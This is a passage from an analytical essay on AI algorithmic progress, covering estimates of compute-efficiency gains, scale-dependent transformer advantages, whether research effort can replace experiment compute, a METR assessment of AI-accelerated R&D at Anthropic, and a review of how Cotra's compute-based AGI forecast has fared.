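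Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make such rates easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on tests. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

In the online discussion of the analysis, a reader objected that the results came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The developers of both models were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, which would make any later model of similar ability look like a great advance. The reader withdrew the objection after the author removed both models, which lowered the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. But the saving is still 30,000-fold a year at one score level and only 2-fold at another, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

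Catching up also differs from advancing the best models. A developer trying to match an existing model knows that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can often train on the existing model's answers. The developers of the first AGI would have no existing AGI to copy. The catch-up rate is therefore less useful for estimating how much compute the first AGI needs than for estimating how soon others could reproduce it with less compute.

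### What falling prices show

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the problem of secret training compute by using the prices companies charge to run their models. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science and mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Competition caused some of this fall, so they looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download these and offer them as a service, so their prices should stay close to cost. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the price still fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

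This matches the rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 for training models, but it applies to running them. A developer can reduce running costs by training a smaller model for longer, or by distillation, which is training a small model to imitate a larger one. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), thinks that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. If he is right, much of the threefold saving depends on someone first training a large model, and it is weak evidence of the resources needed for that training.

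### Best guesses in 2026

Anson Ho, a co-author of the two papers that fitted formulas, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. His best guess was that better algorithms reduced the training compute needed, including compute used after pretraining, 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 50-fold. He called the evidence shoddy and said his guess might change from day to day. He cited a comparison of GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Using older GPT models to convert that difference into compute gives a saving of 2- to 5-fold a year.

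Later work has not settled the matter. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* still gave the range as 3- to 60-fold. The newest combined estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli wants to know how cheaply AI researchers could run, so he gives half the weight to the estimate from prices. He splits the rest equally among the 2024 estimate for language models, an estimate for image recognition, and a very low figure for improvements that help equally at every size. The average is careful and suits his purpose, but it is not mainly an estimate of training efficiency.

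| Source | Evidence | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 tests on one scale | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least compute for each score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 30,000 across score levels |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 3 (running costs) | 1.5 to 6.8 |
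| Epoch AI's newsletter | Judgement from several estimates | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5 (mainly running costs) | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Some ranges in the table are statistical intervals, some are the spread of results, and some are personal judgements, so a narrower range does not always indicate better evidence.

### Why the estimates differ

Developers keep training compute secret, so researchers have few models to compare, and the timing of a single release can make the estimated rate of improvement absurdly high. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute, about a month after Grok 4's release. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a saving of about 240-million-fold in a year.

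The 2024 formula also leaves out differences in how good laboratories' methods are at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, for models below the frontier, techniques private to one developer contribute about as much to efficiency as shared techniques do.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how hidden differences between laboratories can distort the estimates. If laboratories with weaker methods buy extra compute to keep up, their large runs perform poorly for their size. The fitted formula then underestimates the effect of compute and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which overstates algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with the best methods invest most in large runs, the formula underestimates algorithmic progress.

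According to the newsletter, correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. At that limit, the compute needed for a given performance would halve about every six years, slower than Moore's law. This is a possible size for the error, not a measurement, but it shows that the interval of 1.8 to 6.3 leaves out a large source of uncertainty.

Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests used to compare them, so a new model may match an older one on a test with far less compute but still be worse at other work. MIRI's index probably also favours recent models because some of its tasks require using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Ho suspects that such effects make the estimates somewhat too high, but he doubts that they explain most of the progress.

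Post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining, can bias the estimates either way. The 2024 estimate leaves it out, so it omits gains such as those from training models to reason before they answer. Early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics tests, according to the newsletter. But estimates that include the better scores usually leave out the compute used for post-training, because companies seldom publish it. They also omit the extra compute a reasoning model uses every time it answers a question.

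A distilled model learns by imitating a larger one, so its own training compute understates what was needed to produce it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it imitated and took only 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the original. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore leaves models known to be distilled out of its main estimate, while MIRI includes them on the grounds that future developers will have existing models to learn from. Both choices are reasonable for their own questions, but an upper bound on the compute needed for the first AGI has to include the compute used to train any larger model it learned from.

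### Better data or better algorithms

Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two networks have fairly similar designs, and Ho suspects that much of the difference comes from data. Early developers trained on loosely filtered web pages, whereas companies now filter text carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use AI models to generate more.

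Byrnes illustrates this with nanochat, a small model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained for $73. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, although GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes guesses how the 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding hardware improvements, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Better learning algorithms alone would account for only 1.26-fold a year. Byrnes chose these factors to show that the total is compatible with slow progress in algorithms, so they are not evidence that progress was slow. He believes that improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, not counting the transformer and the right settings for training it.

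A public competition provides better evidence because it holds the data fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), by Hans Gundlach, finds that the records are about a 30-fold improvement over the methods of 2019, or 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all of the improvement since the competition began in 2024 came from doing fewer operations, and little came from making the chips work faster. Adding the gains from data raises the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

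Gundlach doubts, however, that most progress comes from better text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, so some of the tenfold gain came from using more varied text and choosing the right amount of it. He guesses that better text alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 2 to 4. He finds the case for data stronger on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics, where examples written for the purpose can help a lot. The competition involves only small models, and some of its winning tricks probably would not work on large ones.

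Even if nobody had another good idea about AI, companies could still filter text with existing tools and pay experts to write more examples, so part of what these estimates count as algorithmic progress might continue. This work would cost money, and it would help mainly with tasks for which somebody can supply good examples.

### Shares of the growth

The table below divides the yearly growth in effective compute, in orders of magnitude, among cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. It uses the growth rates given earlier for price-performance (1.49 times a year) and training costs (3.5 times a year). The combined effect of these two is fairly well known, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year.

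The table's low and high rates for algorithms come from Ho's interval. Its central rate of 4 lies between the estimates of 3 and 6 that came from fitting formulas. A rate of 4 seems more defensible than Ho's 10, which is a judgement about gains that nobody has measured well, but the table includes both.

| Yearly saving from algorithms | Price-performance | Spending | Algorithms and data | Total growth per year |
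|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 2-fold | 17% | 53% | 30% | 10-fold |
| Central, 4-fold | 13% | 41% | 46% | 21-fold |
| Ho's best guess, 10-fold | 10% | 32% | 58% | 52-fold |
| High, 50-fold | 7% | 23% | 70% | 260-fold |

Cheaper hardware contributed least in every row. Algorithms contributed more than spending if they cut the computing power needed by more than 3.5-fold a year, but the evidence does not settle whether they did. The tenfold total that Genewein and colleagues call conservative corresponds to the low row.

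Tadepalli estimates that software accounts for a similar share, 46% (range 31 to 71%), of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. This is weak confirmation because his calculation uses nearly the same growth rate for training compute and a similar kind of estimate for algorithms.

These are shares of effective compute, not of the improvement in performance. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in text prediction between pairs of models to compute and data scaling, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The shares also come from a period when budgets were rising quickly, so they do not show how fast algorithms would have improved without that growth.

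Differences in the yearly rate grow large over time. From 2020 to 2026, a 2-fold yearly saving compounds to 64-fold, a 4-fold saving to about 4,000-fold, and a 50-fold saving to about 16 billion-fold. If savings on existing tests carry over to AGI, a bound calculated for the methods of 2020 is 64 times too high for those of 2026 on the low estimate, and perhaps too high by many orders of magnitude.

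## Whether better algorithms depend on more hardware

Better algorithms may depend on more hardware. A better method may save more compute in a large training run than in a small one, and researchers may need large computers to discover it. AI systems running on those computers now also do some of the research. Dividing the credit for AI progress between hardware and algorithms assumes that either could have improved without the other. The brute-force argument, in which hardware grows while algorithms stay fixed, relies on the same assumption.

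### Taking a modern network apart

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient in about a decade, but the best-known inventions explained less than a factor of 30. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the rest in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they published in 2025 and have since revised.

Researchers took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped in older components one at a time. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

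| Modern component | Compute saved, compared with the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way of marking each token's position in the text | 1.44-fold |
| A newer formula for the response of each artificial neuron | 1.17-fold |
| A different schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | less than 1.05-fold |

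These savings don't multiply. When the researchers reversed four of the changes together, to get something like a 2017 transformer, they measured a 1.33-fold difference in compute, while multiplying the separate savings would give 3.55-fold. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, the standard design before 2017, which reads a text one token at a time while keeping a running memory of it. They measured a 7.9-fold saving, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplication.

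Their explanation is that the parts of a network are suited to one another. A Ford Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, so testing a modern car by swapping in one old part at a time would overstate how much each new part contributes.

Some improvements are hard to test in small networks, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for them from other papers. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, still 290 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

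### A gap that widens with scale

The missing factor could come from improvements that save more compute in larger runs. To look for these, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly the excess loss fell as compute C increased:

LSTM: excess loss ∝ C⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

2017-style transformer: excess loss ∝ C⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁹

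The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Moving from the LSTM to the transformer made the curve much steeper, but the inventions since 2017 hardly changed its slope. To match a 2017-style transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C raised to 0.089/0.067, or C¹·³³. The transformer's saving therefore grows as C⁰·³³, roughly doubling whenever compute grows tenfold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

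Correcting how developers divided compute between network size and training text also saved more at larger scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger network and little for more text. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law showed that this was a mistake. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from the published formulas instead of measuring it. They assumed that developers had followed the 2020 advice, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

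At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, the factors are

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (balancing size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The paper reports a total factor of 3,360, or about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The two changes that depend on scale account for 3.1 of those orders of magnitude, or 88%. Ho and colleagues' total is 6.5 times as large, and better data might account for the difference.

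The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, since the largest experiments used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents changes by up to 25% in either direction, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. A cruder test, which also shifts the curves where there are measurements, gives a range from 17 to 2,160,000. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 for the same years, twice the present figure.

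The comparison may also have been unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Still, the direction of the result seems sound. The transformer's advantage grew within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and their 77-fold estimate at 2017 compute budgets is close to Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of 60-fold.

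Mixture-of-experts designs may belong with the changes that depend on scale. Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), cites two papers on how much compute they save. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the saving keeps growing with compute. The estimates disagree, but either would raise the 88% figure. Some techniques instead become less useful at larger scales. According to another paper Tillman cites, filtering the training text helps small runs but harms sufficiently large ones.

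### A rate that depends on the starting point

Suppose that developers had invented no new algorithms after 2017 and had only trained the same transformer with more compute every year. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's compute saving over an LSTM grows as C⁰·³³, where C is training compute, the saving would have risen by a factor of 4.1⁰·³³, or about 1.6, every year. Comparing each year's model with an LSTM would therefore have shown algorithms improving by about 60% a year, while comparing it with the 2017 transformer would have shown no improvement.

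A yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little unless it comes with a reference method and an amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers, and both measurements are correct.

A scaling law fitted to transformers, such as the one in the Direct Approach, already includes everything a transformer gains from scale. A forecaster who lowers the resulting bound every year by a rate measured against LSTMs counts part of that gain twice. The savings given earlier for 2020 to 2026, from 64-fold to 16 billion-fold, may be too large for this reason, at least for methods that already use transformers.

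Algorithmic efficiency also improves much more slowly at a fixed compute budget. Tillman works from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which gave a gain of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would still have come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

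An experiment on newer methods also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained models with each combination using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The newest text reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying the two separate reductions would give about 44-fold, roughly three times as much, so here too the savings don't multiply.

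Patel and Han still see value in work on model design. As networks and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle until data reaches them. Much research has gone into solving these problems. The solutions save little compute in a small training run but make a large one possible. By this account, part of hardware's contribution to AI also depended on better algorithms, because developers could not have used the hardware without them.

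### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that AI progress depends on computing power comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually do better. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. The same happened in computer vision and Go.

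Sutton argues that researchers act as if computing power were fixed, in which case adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computing power becomes available, and the methods that can use it do best. He names two such methods, search and learning.

Sutton's essay supports only part of the argument for brute force. He compares methods by how well they scale, but researchers had to invent the ones that scale well. LSTMs are also a general learning method, yet an LSTM trained with as much compute as a modern transformer would do much worse. His examples come from fields where the winning method is already known, so they don't show that any method known today will keep improving all the way to AGI.

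The essay does explain why a good algorithm may look unimpressive for years. Tillman adds that more compute makes such methods easier to recognise. If a new design cuts the compute needed 3-fold at today's budgets and 100-fold at those of a few years from now, a researcher with the larger budget needs less judgement to notice it. In 2026 even a badly built transformer would plainly beat an LSTM. Researchers who can't afford large runs might all miss a method that does worse than existing ones until it is run at large scale.

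### What discoveries have cost

Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute developers used to find 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that took substantial resources, the compute used doubled every year. But about half of the 36 would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concluded that a cap on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

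This count doesn't weigh innovations by how much computing power they saved. If two changes account for 88% of the gain, the computing power needed to develop those two matters much more than what the others needed, and it differed greatly between them. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reports training the larger version for three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 chips. That is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in less than a day. DeepMind used more than 400 training runs to correct the balance between model size and training data, and a further 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train Chinchilla as a test.

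The most important invention took little computing power, at least if we leave out the failed attempts, which nobody counted. The one that took a lot might have needed less. Later researchers traced the error in OpenAI's advice partly to its small networks, but also to leaving some parameters out of the count and using a poor training schedule. A careful team could have corrected the last two problems without a giant run. These cases suggest that small experiments can produce large gains, although it may take a much larger run to show how large they are.

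### Can research effort replace experiments?

If hardware stopped improving, laboratories could still hire more people or put more AI systems to work on research. How much this would help depends on how well research effort can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula that here takes the form

P = (½Wʳ + ½Kʳ)¹ᐟʳ

P is the pace of research, W is the amount of research work and K is the compute available for experiments, all set to 1 at the start. The weights of ½ make work and compute equally important at first. The number r describes how easily one can replace the other. Its maximum is 1, where they are perfect substitutes, and the further it falls below zero, the more each depends on the other.

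Take r = −1 and hold experiment compute at 1. Ten times as much research work gives

P = 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

Suppose research speed follows a constant-elasticity model that gives equal weight to research work and computing power, where a higher r means that one can more easily replace the other. If computing power stays fixed and r = −1, a thousand times as much work makes research 1.998 times as fast, and no amount makes it more than twice as fast, because researchers run out of experiments to plan and results to interpret. For any negative r, the maximum speedup is ½ to the power of 1/r, which is 32 for r = −0.2. There is no maximum when r is 0 or higher. With r = 0, a hundred times as much work makes research ten times as fast.

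The dispute is therefore mostly about one number, which nobody has measured well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted formulas of this kind to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version, research work could easily replace compute, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models, each depended heavily on the other.

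The two versions differ over whether small experiments predict what happens in large ones. If they do, researchers with more time can make up for scarce compute by designing better small tests and stopping hopeless ones early. If a method's value appears only at full size, they have to test it there, and the number of such tests they can run grows only if their compute grows faster than the largest models do. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support both sides. Their small runs showed that the transformer's curve was steeper, but not whether all the changes together would make training 500 or 35,000 times more efficient at 2023 compute budgets.

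Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has argued that faster coding can raise a researcher's output only so far if the other tasks are a strict bottleneck. If those tasks took half the researcher's time before coding sped up, output can at most double. *My picture of the present in AI* applies the same reasoning to a whole company and estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one part of research, which also needs experiments, and because AI progress also comes from larger training runs and more data.

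### When AI does the research

The best evidence on what AI research assistants contribute comes from Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after spending eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

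METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. People still directed the research, mostly using AI as an assistant.

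The company's employees thought that AI helped them far more than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model put themselves at about 12 times their unaided productivity. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a company need not speed up as much as its staff. With r = −1, the formula gives a 1.8-fold increase in pace for a 12-fold increase in research work. The match with METR's estimate may be a coincidence, since nobody knows r and the employees may have been wrong.

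Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Still, METR had far better access than anyone else who has tried to measure this, and a real acceleration seems more likely than not.

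METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times and was not confident. Forethought similarly argued in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that the need to collect data would slow an acceleration without stopping it. Some of the work on data could also be automated. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training text are of a kind automated researchers could find by trial and error.

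None of this shows what would happen if computing power stopped growing. Anthropic's research sped up while its spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year. That growth had not accelerated, but it still provided more chips each month for training, experiments and running the assistants. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between AI researchers and experiments. It could add to both only by making each run use less computing power, which requires the better algorithms that the research is meant to find.

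### How much room is left

Automated research could make a large difference only if large efficiency gains remain to be found. Forethought's 2025 analysis *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimated that training could become 9 to 15 orders of magnitude more efficient. At the central rate used earlier, a fourfold improvement each year, gains of that size would take 15 to 25 years.

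The estimate starts from the human brain, which shows that more efficient learning is possible, and adds judgements about how far engineers could improve on it. The first part is fairly solid. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train Astra. The comparison is rough because it leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain, and because Astra stores far more facts than any person. But the brain's efficiency accounts for only about three orders of magnitude. Most of the range must come from learning methods better than the brain's, which nobody has seen.

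A saving of 11 orders of magnitude, near the middle of the range, would reduce the computation needed for Cotra's long-horizon network from 10³⁸ FLOP to 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount Astra took. But the estimate is no reason to expect such a saving by any particular date, or without much more hardware for experiments.

### Holding one side fixed

In the brute-force argument, "algorithms stay fixed" has to mean that developers keep a known kind of network and a known way of training it, but can still adjust settings, repair instabilities and adapt the program to new chips. If they kept the same network and settings and only added chips, the run would probably fail long before it reached 10³¹ FLOP, for the reasons Patel and Han give. The adjustments are ordinary engineering, and AI can already do much of it. But the bound then depends on that engineering going well at sizes nobody has tried.

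Holding algorithms fixed stops making sense in one case, when scaling up a known method produces a system that can do AI research. More compute then leads to new ideas as well as larger runs, even if humans have no more ideas of their own. A brute-force route to AGI might then need only enough compute to train a competent AI researcher and run it. This could be much less than Cotra's larger anchors, but nobody can calculate the amount without knowing r and how hard the remaining discoveries are.

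Freezing hardware would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. According to Tillman's figures, holding each run at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have roughly halved the pace of algorithmic progress since 2017, and laboratories would also have had fewer experiments to learn from. But progress would not have stopped, because the transformer took little compute to find and was useful even in small runs. A freeze today would leave laboratories with far more compute than 10¹⁸ FLOP. They have had little time to explore what works at 10²⁷ FLOP, so they might still have several years of discoveries to make at that scale.

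The answer matters to people who want to slow AI down. Tillman discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, the cap would work better than its designers expected and the restrictions on research would matter less. Another proposal, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing work on algorithms. Tillman doubts this is possible, because each increase in compute would make new algorithms more rewarding and easier to notice.

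## How forecasts built on these bounds have fared

Since the 1980s, forecasters have used estimates of computing power to predict when AGI will arrive, and some of the predicted dates have passed. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and that AGI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but AGI did not arrive then. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Moravec had already moved his AGI forecast to 2040 in 1999.

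Cotra's 2020 report is a better test than a forecast that gives only a date, because she forecast each input separately. Readers can compare those forecasts with what happened, even though her final date is still far off.

### A median of 2050

Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* on 18 September 2020. As she recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she then put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. According to Epoch AI, her model gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision. The model gave an 8% chance before 2030 and 78% before 2100.

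To get a date, Cotra first combined her anchors into one distribution for the compute that a transformative model would need with 2020 methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* puts the median at 10³⁵ FLOP. She then made three forecasts about how quickly developers would approach that amount:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
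- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

Expressed as yearly growth, the three trends multiply to

1.32 (price) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (algorithms) ≈ 2.5

GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, 12 orders of magnitude less than the median requirement. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, the gap shrinks by 0.4 orders of magnitude annually and closes after 30 years, in 2050. This calculation leaves out the limits on each trend and the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025, but its result is close enough to hers to show how each input affects the forecast.

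### Which inputs were wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, reviewed the forecast. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the inputs used by Cotra and Davidson with later measurements from Epoch AI. Alexander writes that the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured improvement was 200%, or threefold.

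The forecast of 3.6-fold annual growth is probably a mistake. Cotra's trends multiply to about 2.5, and Crox also gives 2.5 as the growth rate in Davidson's original model. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would have put Cotra's median near 2042 instead of 2050. The number 3.6 appears in the comparison as the measured growth in physical compute. Multiplying it by 3.0 for algorithms gives a measured total of roughly 10.7, while Crox's text gives about 12 because it uses a slightly higher figure for training compute.

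The correction makes the forecast look worse, but it also divides the error more evenly between algorithms and physical compute. Algorithms account for a little over half of the difference between 2.5 and 10.7, measured in orders of magnitude. Physical compute accounts for the rest, because it grew 3.6-fold a year instead of about 1.9-fold.

The next table keeps Cotra's requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP and changes only the growth rates.

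| Rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year it reaches 10³⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All of Cotra's | 2.5-fold | 2050 |
| Algorithms at the rate Hernandez and Brown measured | 3.1-fold | 2044 |
| Algorithms threefold a year | 5.6-fold | 2036 |
| Everything at the measured rates | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to reach the same performance halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative model because researchers could work directly on the image recognition benchmark but not on a model that didn't exist yet. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any of the other three main parts of her forecast.

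Using the study's rate unchanged would have moved Cotra's date by only about six years, so most of the error came from the study. Alexander attributes the study's error to its choice of task. Matching a 2012 image classifier was easy by 2019, and progress on easy tasks tends to be slower because researchers have already found the large efficiency gains. The threefold rate is uncertain, since later estimates for language models range from 2-fold to 50-fold, but nearly all are above Cotra's.

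Alexander adds that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP, both for 2022 algorithms. Faster growth alone moved Davidson's date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox lowered the requirement because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024, worth about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox placed full automation a little over five orders of magnitude above those systems. With both changes, his central date was late 2028 and the average over his scenarios was 2030.

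So the earlier date depends about as much on a new guess at the requirement as on measured trends. The 2.5% is hard to check, and so is the assumption that the remaining tasks get harder at the rate Davidson supposed. In Crox's fastest scenario, AI can do every task by the end of 2026. METR found people still directing the research at Anthropic in October, so little time is left for this to happen.

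Alexander calls Cotra's date twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, because the event has not happened. Those forecasts have moved steadily earlier. Cotra changed her median to 2040 in 2022. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January 2026 predictions about software engineering already seemed much too conservative a month later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

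The main criticism of Cotra's hardware forecast came in 2022, when *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* called it too optimistic to expect prices to halve every 2.5 years for half a century and concluded that her date was too early. So far the price of AI computation has fallen faster than she expected, halving about every 1.7 years since 2023. The criticism may still prove right about the 2040s, but developers may not need so much cheap hardware if the other inputs keep growing as they have.

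### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

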